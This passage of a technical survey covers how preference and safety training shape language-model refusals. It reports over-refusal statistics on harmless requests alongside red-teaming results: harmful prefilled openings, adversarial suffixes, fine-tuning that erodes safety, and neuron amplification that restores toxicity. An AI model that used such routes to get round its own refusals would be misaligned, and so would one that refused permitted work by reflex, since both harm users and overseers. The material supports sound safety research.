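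SimPO computes its margin from the current model's probabilities, without a reference model, so a strong initial preference for compliance still lowers the margin. But SimPO averages log-probabilities per token, so its margin doesn't give the odds of refusing. Suppose a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −20 and a 200-token harmful answer has −100. The refusal is far more likely as a complete text, but its average is −1 per token against −0.5 for the harmful answer, so SimPO's margin is negative.

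Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target that training shouldn't exceed. Rho gives its loss as

(relative gain − 1/(2β))²

where the relative gain is the reward margin before multiplication by β. The loss is lowest when the gain is exactly 1/(2β) nats, and training pushes back if it goes higher. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which would again turn a log-odds of −3.8 into +1.2. It would also leave a prompt that starts at −10 on the side of compliance.

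Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with IPO, and the models again refused less after training on their own answers. IPO's target for the difference between two answers therefore doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. This experiment used direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

Newer methods set a separate target margin for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* raises the target for pairs that already have a large reward margin and lowers it for pairs with a small one, because small margins can indicate unreliable labels. Rho does nearly the opposite. It uses a separate reward model to estimate how much better the preferred answer is, and training pushes harder when the difference is small.

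The choice could matter for safety because the prompts with the smallest gaps account for most rare compliance. A lower target for pairs that the model has barely learned could leave the gaps on those prompts small, although it would also limit the damage from wrong labels. Rho's method doesn't target these prompts directly either, since a reward model may score refusal far above compliance on a request where the language model itself has only a small gap.

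Neither method's main experiments tested whether a model keeps refusing under attack. Dynamic targets improved results by an average of 4.4% on three tests of general chat quality, and Rho's experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. These results show that adjusting the target can improve ordinary answers, but not that it makes a refusal harder to overturn.

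## Does training separate harmful from harmless requests better, or only refuse more?

A wider refusal–compliance gap on harmful prompts could mean that training taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that the model now refuses more readily, whatever the request. Li and Liu used only harmful prompts, so their measurements fit either explanation.

### Common and differential change

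Suppose training raises the log-odds of refusal by 6 on the average harmful prompt and by 4 on the average harmless one. The common part of this change is 5, the average of the two increases, and the differential part is 2, the difference between them. If the log-odds change by a on harmful prompts and by b on harmless ones, then

common part = (a + b) / 2

differential part = a − b

The common part moves the refusal boundary. Adding 5 to every prompt's log-odds of refusal gives the same decisions as leaving the model unchanged and refusing whenever the log-odds exceed −5 instead of 0. The differential part moves harmful and harmless prompts apart.

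In the log-odds formula for preference training, if refusing earns the same extra reward on every prompt, the log-odds of refusing change by the same amount on every prompt, so the change is entirely common. If refusing earns 0.5 more than complying on harmful prompts and 0.2 less on harmless ones, then at β = 0.1 the log-odds change by +5 and −2. The common part is the average of these changes, 1.5, and the differential part is the difference between them, 7. If the data set contains only harmful requests, it doesn't determine the reward for refusing harmless ones, so the change on harmless requests depends on how the model generalizes.

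Doubling every logit doubles the differential part, just as it doubles the gap itself. It also doubles the spread of the gaps within each group, so dividing the differential part by that spread removes the effect of scale.

### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, makes this correction. A hit is the refusal of a harmful request, and a false alarm is the refusal of a harmless one. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) are

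d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, written Φ⁻¹ in the smoothing formulas, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. The formulas assume that the model gives every request a refusal score and refuses when the score passes a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Lowering c makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

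Suppose training raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 98% and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 25%. Then d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.73 and c falls from 0.18 to −0.69. The model refuses much more often and is slightly worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. If d′ had stayed at 2.93, the model could have refused 98% of harmful requests while refusing only 19% of harmless ones.

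A lower criterion for refusing still gives some protection. If an attack lowers the refusal scores of harmful requests by one standard deviation, the original model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 61%, while the retrained model's falls from 98% to 85%. But the retrained model now also refuses one harmless request in four.

If the two score distributions aren't equally wide, d′ can change when only the threshold moves. Suppose harmful requests have an average score of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0 reduces d′ from 2.25 to 1.5, although the scores haven't changed. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability to separate the two kinds of request has changed. Researchers who have a graded score for each request can instead compute an AUC, which doesn't depend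 on the threshold.

### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts (instructions the model receives before the user's request) in eight families with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts, explicit prompts, and explicit prompts with a fallback rule for uncertain cases. They tested ten open models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt.

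The prompt family had a much larger effect on the criterion, c, than on sensitivity, d′. Partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. All 13 models had a lower c under prompts about refusing (average 0.302) than under prompts about answering (average 0.553). Clearer instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for prompts with a fallback rule, but had no significant effect on d′.

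Differences between models were far larger. Among the open models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. DeepSeek made the lowest-scoring model by training Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 2.29, on the output of a reasoning model. That training may have made the model much worse at separating harmful from harmless requests, though it wasn't aimed at safety and also changed the style of the replies.

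The three frontier models had d′ scores of 4.08 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 3.14 (GPT-6 Astra) and 2.88 (Claude Opus 5.5), but on samples of only 28 to 30 requests. Because z is infinite at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses the same correction to measure how well models predict their own refusals. The correction makes the highest possible d′ depend on sample size. With one reply per request, a perfect record on 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests gives a d′ of 3.57, while a perfect record on 600 and 250 gives 6.02. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all the models on the same 28 requests, the prompt family still affected c more than d′ (0.215 against 0.060).

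Their d′ also depends on what counts as a refusal. A reply that declines a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative counts as a miss, so the measure penalizes models trained to give safe completions. In a check of 105 replies from the frontier models, a human rater agreed with the automatic labels 68.6% of the time, and most disagreements involved this kind of safe help.

### Training can move either one

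The system-prompt study kept each model's weights fixed, so it doesn't show what training does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) changed the weights, but studied decisions about using tools rather than refusals. One example is whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores how much each action would help, and the team fits a curve to the model's rate of "Yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope corresponds to d′, and the score at which it crosses 50% corresponds to c.

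The team tried to move only the criterion by adding a fixed direction to a model's hidden states, which made it more likely to act. They then trained an unaltered copy of the model to reproduce the altered model's answer probabilities. In Gemma-3-12b, the crossing point moved from 2.17 to 0.30, while the slope barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.35. Accuracy rose from 59% to 61%. Training the same model on correct answers raised the slope to 1.56 and accuracy to 83%, and brought the crossing point close to zero. The other three models showed broadly the same pattern.

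The change in criterion carried over to six other benchmarks, including two without Yes-or-No answers. The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over, since results on other benchmarks were no better than after training on shuffled labels. If refusal behaves the same way, safety training on one topic could make a model refuse more on many topics but improve its judgement only on requests like those in training.

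### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread through gradients. The gradient of a prompt's refusal score is how much the score changes as each weight increases. Training on one prompt raises another prompt's score roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' gradients.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its score is (1, 1) for a harmful prompt and (1, 0.2) for a harmless prompt that sounds alarming. A training step of (1, 1) raises the harmful prompt's score by 2 and the harmless prompt's by 1.2, so the common part (the average) is 1.6 and the differential part (the difference) is 0.8. If the harmless prompt's gradient were (0.2, −0.1), the same step would raise its score by 0.1, and the differential part would be 1.9.

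The paper tracked refusals of harmful prompts and of alarming but harmless ones during supervised fine-tuning, and found that they rose together. The gradients for the two kinds of prompt were highly similar from the start, and the similarity stayed fairly stable, so ordinary training on refusals did little to separate them. The paper's remedy is to add a stage before safety training that pushes the hidden states of the two kinds of prompt apart at a middle layer.

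For Qwen2.5-7B, this stage raised compliance with the harmless prompts in OR-Bench from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts hardly changed (95% to 94%). If we count every safe reply as a refusal, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 2.1. Adding the same alarming but harmless prompts, with answers, to ordinary fine-tuning raised d′ only to about 1.7. The extra stage also made general answers worse, as a judge preferred them to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 45.8% of the time. The method did even better on XSTest, but that result is less informative because the extra stage trained on prompts from that test.

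*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* looks for the cause of unnecessary refusals in the wording of the training data. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". When developers pair the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate these phrases with refusing. The team had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. They tested the rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 whose earlier refusal training had been undone. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone.

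The team then trained the model on refusals mixed with either about 22,000 answered general instructions or 248 answered harmless requests made from the leftovers. The table gives refusal rates on JailbreakBench, which has matching harmful and harmless requests, and the d′ and c calculated from these rates after the correction for small samples.

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
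|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Supervised, general instructions | 100% | 96% | 0.88 | −2.14 |
| Supervised, matched requests | 97% | 56% | 1.67 | −0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, general instructions | 100% | 67% | 2.14 | −1.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched requests | 95% | 18% | 2.51 | −0.35 |

Every method improved discrimination (d′) between harmful and harmless requests, but also made the model much more willing to refuse. With general instructions, supervised training mostly shifted the criterion for refusing (c). Just 248 matched requests raised d′ and reversed part of the shift in c. The paper says that its method brings false refusals below their starting level, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning did not do so on any of the five tests. In a variant that trained Llama 2 to refuse after an agreeable opening, false refusals fell from 56% to 39% on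 JailbreakBench but rose on the other four tests.

The d′ values are rough because they come from about 100 requests of each kind, with refusals identified by keyword search. The low starting value also doesn't show that the model couldn't detect harm, since a model that has lost its tendency to refuse may detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

### Training on both sides of the boundary

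*Safety for Whom?* describes the most direct test, in which a team trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but keep answering factual questions about politics. The team calls the method self-distillation because the model is trained on refusals it wrote when instructed to refuse.

Training on about 40,000 harmful political requests, with no harmless ones, raised refusals of such requests from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut unsafe replies on three broader safety tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also raised refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%. Nearly all the improvement came from refusing more. d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, while c, which is lower when the model refuses more readily, dropped from 1.7 to −0.8. These are rough estimates because they combine refusal rates for prompts on different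 subjects.

The team also built pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in intent. One harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and its harmful partner asks for an argument that the force acted maliciously and deserves condemnation. The team added about 5,000 harmless requests of this kind to the training data and penalized the model for moving away from the answers it would have given to them before safety training.

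| Training data | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without harmless halves of pairs | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| With harmless halves of pairs | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.89 | 0.29 |

These rates come from 1,539 new pairs. The criterion rose, so the model refused less overall, but this explains only part of the improvement. If d′ had stayed at 1.84, cutting false refusals to 4.16% would have reduced refusals of harmful requests to about 54%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but repeating some of the training runs with a different random seed changed false refusals on the pairs by at most 6.5 percentage points, much less than the 29-point drop here.

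The effect was even clearer in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before the team added harmless requests from pairs, the model refused the harmful request in 85.3% of pairs and the harmless one in 82.0%, so it hardly distinguished them (d′ of 0.13). Afterwards it refused 81.0% of the harmful requests and 28.7% of the harmless ones (d′ of 1.44). However, false refusals on XSTest didn't fall in either model in this comparison. The pairs improved discrimination near the political boundary but not in general. The gains from correct labels were similarly local in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

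### Before and after preference training

The experiments with paired requests used supervised losses, and the reinforcement learning run in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* used a rule-based reward instead of preferences. No published study appears to measure d′ for refusals before and after preference training, so the best available evidence is indirect.

In the Hausa study, false refusals fell from 40.5% to 11% after DPO. If the true refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed the same, d′ rose by about 1.0. But that rate could have fallen even though the model refused every harmful prompt in the test. A fall from 99.9% to 99%, which a small test could easily miss, would cancel three-quarters of the gain. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO usually reduced harmful answers and increased over-refusal, which implies a lower criterion but doesn't determine how d′ changed.

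The closest direct measurement is of judgements other than harmfulness. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with the versions their developers had trained further into assistants. The assistants distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts less well than the base models did, with d′ lower by 0.34 on average, but several were better at distinguishing true statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", from false ones. In the two models with published checkpoints for each stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

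Simple classifiers identified the correct answer from the models' hidden states much better than the models did in their own answers. On the authorship task, the classifiers' median d′ was between 1.35 and 3.70, depending on the type of text, while many of the models' own answers were close to chance or worse. A model can therefore represent the information needed for a judgement without using it. A low d′ for refusals thus doesn't prove that the model can't recognize harm, and training could raise d′ by changing how the model uses what it already represents.

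### DPO as an offset

Experiments suggest that DPO leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and teaches it to bypass them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to prefer polite continuations over toxic ones. They first found neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector v to the hidden state x. The multiplier, called the neuron's activation, depends on the inner product k·x, where k is another fixed vector.

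DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the vectors of the toxic neurons hardly changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent shift in the hidden states, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. The offset makes the toxic neurons less active by lowering k·x, the dot product of a neuron's k vector and the hidden state x. In a simplified neuron that is active only when k·x is positive, an offset that lowers k·x by 2.5 turns the neuron off for a prompt with k·x = 2 but not for one with k·x = 4. Like a change in criterion, the offset moves the point at which the behaviour starts. Amplifying the k vectors of seven toxic neurons returned the toxicity score to 0.458, which confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text.

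Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute how much the toxic neurons matter. They took four models without DPO, set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and measured how much toxicity fell. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small changes across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the hidden state less towards toxicity and the others pushed it more, for a net reduction.

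Their results support the other half of Lee and colleagues' account, since the neurons' output vectors again barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.99 between the vectors before and after DPO. Adjusting activations according to how each neuron aligns with a single toxicity direction also matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in toxicity, without training.

Neither study settles whether DPO improves discrimination, because both measured the shift on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. If ordinary prompts shift just as far, DPO has mainly moved the criterion, but if they shift less, it has also separated the two groups of prompts. The models also continued text instead of answering requests, so toxicity could fall without them refusing anything.

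## Does a wide gap at the first word protect the rest of the answer?

A wide gap in favor of refusal at the first token makes a harmful answer unlikely to start, but it doesn't show what the model would do once one had begun. Sampling or an attack can still produce an unlikely opening. The model then scores each later token based on the text so far, so safety also depends on the gaps at later tokens.

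### The smallest gap along an answer

For a fixed harmful answer, we can measure the gap before each token, meaning how strongly the model favours turning back to a refusal over continuing. We can define the answer's margin as the smallest of these gaps, just as Ng and Ma define a data set's margin by the example with the smallest margin. If the answer's margin is positive, the model favours refusing over continuing at every token.

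Suppose the gaps before the five tokens of a short harmful answer are 12, 4, −1, −5 and −5. The first gap is wide, but the margin of the whole answer is −5. If refusing and continuing are the only options at each step, the model produces all five tokens in about one of every 12.5 million sampled replies. If the first two tokens are already in place, the model adds the other three 72% of the time. Training that raises the first gap from 12 to 20 makes the whole answer about 3,000 times rarer but doesn't change the 72%.

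Using the smallest gap as the margin is cautious. If the gaps are 12, −1 and 9, the margin is −1, even though a model that complied at the second token would almost certainly refuse at the third.

### What safety training changes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which have only been pretrained. For each of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set, they took a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in that answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the base model's.

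For example, if the chat model gives refusal a probability of 99% at some position and the base model gives it 10%, with compliance as the only alternative, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 12% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.002. In both model families, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

The divergence reflects any change in the next-token probabilities, including those unrelated to safety, so Qi and colleagues also tested behaviour by starting the chat models' replies with the opening tokens of the harmful answers. As the opening got longer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

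They then ran the opposite test on the base models by starting their replies with a refusal. Without this opening, Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching the models to begin with a refusal.

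Training also does little to teach models more than this. People who write example answers don't usually write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. RLHF scores replies that the model generates itself, so once these nearly always open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes a harmful continuation.

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training that changes only the opening of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they added a penalty that mainly discouraged changes in the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

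A model may still recognize that its answer is harmful when the gap is negative late in the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to identify from hidden states as they get longer. The signal is clear when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the answer's own tokens.

### Training on answers that recover

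Qi and colleagues tried to make the change deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately, and otherwise they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. They also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers, to keep it useful. DOOR, which has separate training objectives for refusal and harmful content, also uses examples where the refusal begins partway through a harmful answer.

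The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-generated suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Machine-generated suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement was greatest on harmful openings, which closely resemble the training examples. The other tests are better evidence of a general gain, and the model still failed fairly often on them. The divergence from the base model also increased at later tokens, as intended. On a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 49.5% of the time, down only from 51.8%, though this test doesn't measure over-refusal.

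The result carries over to a newer model. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as one part of a larger defence. This part alone reduced the success rate of 10-token harmful openings from 81.5% to 0.6%.

The protection can weaken beyond the depth covered in training. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens. Attacks with 25-token openings then succeeded 3.8% of the time, those with 50-token openings 9.0%, and those with 100-token openings 20.9%. All three rates were far below the 75% to 84% measured after training on ordinary refusals.

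Preference training can also affect later tokens without such examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sorted preference pairs by difficulty, judging a pair easier if the untrained model's answer was closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. They then ran DPO in three stages, from easy to hard, using the model trained in each stage as the reference model for the next. Compared with ordinary DPO, this lowered the average success rate of five attacks by 16.5 percentage points and extended the effect of training beyond the first few tokens.

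Updating the reference model may help because it resets every reward margin to zero. The DPO weight then returns to 0.5, so pairs that were close to saturation influence training again.

### Why later tokens learn little

Lyu and colleagues trace shallow alignment to autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Supervised training raises the logit of each correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, a first refusal token with a probability of 0.05 gets an update of strength 0.95, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 gets an update of strength 0.01, which is 95 times weaker.

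Their proof assumes that, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every token in the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, whether that answer is a refusal or harmful.

Let A be the matrix that records how much each token's probability changes as each logit changes, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of its squared entries. If the next token in the answer has probability p, then

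‖A‖² ≤ 1 − p² < 2ε

At p = 0.99, the middle expression is about 0.02. If C is an upper bound on how fast the logits change with the model's weights, the next-token probabilities after t_c change at a rate of at most C√(2ε).

The gradient of the supervised loss is a sum of one term per token, and each term after t_c has a size of at most

C√(2ε) / (1 − ε)

The DPO gradient contains the same kind of term for every token of the refusal and the harmful answer, each multiplied by the DPO weight, so the bound covers the late tokens of both. DPO makes the harmful answer's opening less likely but hardly changes how the model would continue it. The rest of the proof shows that this holds over many training steps, so the final model stays close to the base model at late positions.

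The bound applies to each late token separately, so their contributions can add up. At ε = 0.01, one late token contributes at most about 0.14C, but 100 of them could together contribute about 14C. The proof also sets no minimum for the early tokens' contribution. The result for many training steps requires a learning rate low enough to limit how far the weights move overall.

The assumption holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. The team calls this a "soft" version of the assumption, since 0.5 is high for one exact token when many other wordings would be acceptable.

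At p = 0.5, the bound on ‖A‖² is 0.75 instead of 0.02, which is too weak to show that learning stops at late tokens. The update strength is 0.5, roughly half that of a first token with a probability of 0.05. An average of 0.5 could also come from a mix of many near-certain tokens and some surprising ones, and the surprising ones would still produce strong updates. The measurements therefore support weaker learning at later tokens, but not the near-total suppression in the theorem.

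*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on confidence. It argues that early tokens get stronger training signals because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. If so, the model should learn late tokens slowly even when it gives them low probability. Recovery training worked with only 256 requests, which fits the account of Lyu and colleagues somewhat better, because the model gives a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer very low probability, and that should produce a large update. This result doesn't rule out the rival explanation, which predicts that learning is weaker at late positions, not absent.

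### Where reasoning models decide

A reasoning model's refusal can be settled before it writes its reasoning, during the reasoning, or when it moves on to the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models. They generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

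The scores varied less among answers that shared the same reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, their average standard deviation was 0.212 across all of a prompt's answers and 0.108 across answers with the same reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.045 and 0.003.

Part of this drop comes from the arithmetic. If one of the 25 answers complies, the standard deviation is 0.20 over all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five groups, even if the reasoning had no influence. This can't explain the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B, so in that model the reasoning clearly carries information about the outcome.

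Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the reasoning. The DeepSeek model often settled the outcome in its first sentence, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. With GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually. Its developers had trained it to reason about safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

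In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the first reasoning token of four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B. It predicted, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The token itself predicted little or nothing, so measuring the gap between word lists at that position would miss most of this information.

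They also cut the reasoning off at different points and generated eight answers from each point. If a share q of the answers are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the outcome is, from 0 when all eight agree to 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, which is close to the 0.19 that a refusal rate of 95% gives.

These averages cover all prompts, many of which may have an obvious answer, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts with uncertain outcomes. An early decision can still be correct, but turning on reasoning didn't make any model both comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Existing methods for making reasoning models safer mostly increased over-refusal, suggesting they lower the criterion for refusing.

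Refusal can also disappear just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a hidden state how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and increased refusals.

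The classifier learned from refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary chats, so its estimate may partly reflect whether the model recognizes harm. In that case, the high estimates during the reasoning wouldn't show that the model was ever close to refusing. But Yin and colleagues also found the problem easy to repair. They selected the 700 training examples with the largest drops in the estimate from about 40,000. Training on these reduced the share of harmful replies from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another.

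*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in a reasoning model depends on both its hidden states and its written reasoning, so measuring only one can miss part of the protection. Training can also move the decision to a known place. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision before it replies. The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so in such a model the gap at the decision token should be more informative than the gap at the first word.

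### Three training methods compared

Models with similar refusal rates can also compute their refusals differently. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with each of three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training that needs no reference model.

The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, followed by the rate of false refusals on XSTest.

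| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO made every model most resistant to attacks, while SFT with reasoning caused fewer false refusals in Gemma and Qwen. If we count every safe reply as a refusal, d′ was −0.2 for Llama, 0.5 for Gemma and 0.1 for Qwen after ordinary SFT, and 1.2, 2.3 and 1.4 after ORPO. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from separate tests with different scoring. The team used a guard model to judge replies to harmful prompts but keyword matching to find refusals of harmless ones. ORPO also needed a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different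 training set, which may explain part of its lead.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how each model computes refusals by comparing refusal directions and replacing the output of individual components to measure their effect. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary SFT. After SFT with reasoning, one of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had the largest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several of these blocks.

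They looked for three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that don't reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three, and improving one consistently weakened another.

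## Can training against worst-case inputs widen the margin?

Ordinary safety training can lower its loss just by raising the score for refusal. Adversarial training also trains the model to refuse the nearby versions of each harmful prompt that come closest to changing its decision. It is therefore meant to widen the geometric margin, the distance from a prompt to the nearest input where the model stops refusing.

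### Training at the worst point

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula. Training looks for model weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in T(x) of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is a prompt, δ is a change to it, and the perturbation set T(x) contains every change that training allows. The inner step finds the change that most reduces the refusal–compliance gap, and the outer step trains the model to refuse the changed prompt.

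The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows why training against worst-case inputs targets distance from the boundary. The input (2, 1) scores 10 and lies 2 units from the boundary. If training allows changes of up to 2.1 units, the worst one lowers the score by 2.1 · 5 = 10.5, to −0.5. Doubling the weights raises the original score to 20 but lowers the worst score to −1, so the loss rises. Changing the weights to (4, 2) instead helps. The input still scores 10, but the length of the weight vector falls from 5 to 4.47, so the distance to the boundary grows to 2.24 and the worst score rises to about 0.6.

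Once every example is further from the boundary than the allowed change, increasing the weights lowers the loss again, and training does less to widen the margin. In a deep network, the search can also miss the worst change, so this training doesn't provide a certified radius.

### Perturbing the embeddings

An earlier method called R2D2 searches for the worst-case text, which is slow because it takes about 2,570 passes through the model to build one adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb the embeddings instead. Each token's vector can move by 5% to 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model, and they use ten gradient steps to search for the move that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Their training runs needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

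The first version tested, CAT, makes a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the perturbed prompt, and also trains on ordinary conversations. The second, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It uses the IPO loss to compare the trained model at the perturbed prompt with the reference model at the original prompt. At β = 0.25, the target gain is 2 nats, so if the reference model favours refusal by 8 nats on the original prompt, the trained model should favour it by 10 nats even under the worst perturbation.

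The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful prompts and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Machine-generated suffixes | Requests rewritten by another model | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
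| with CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
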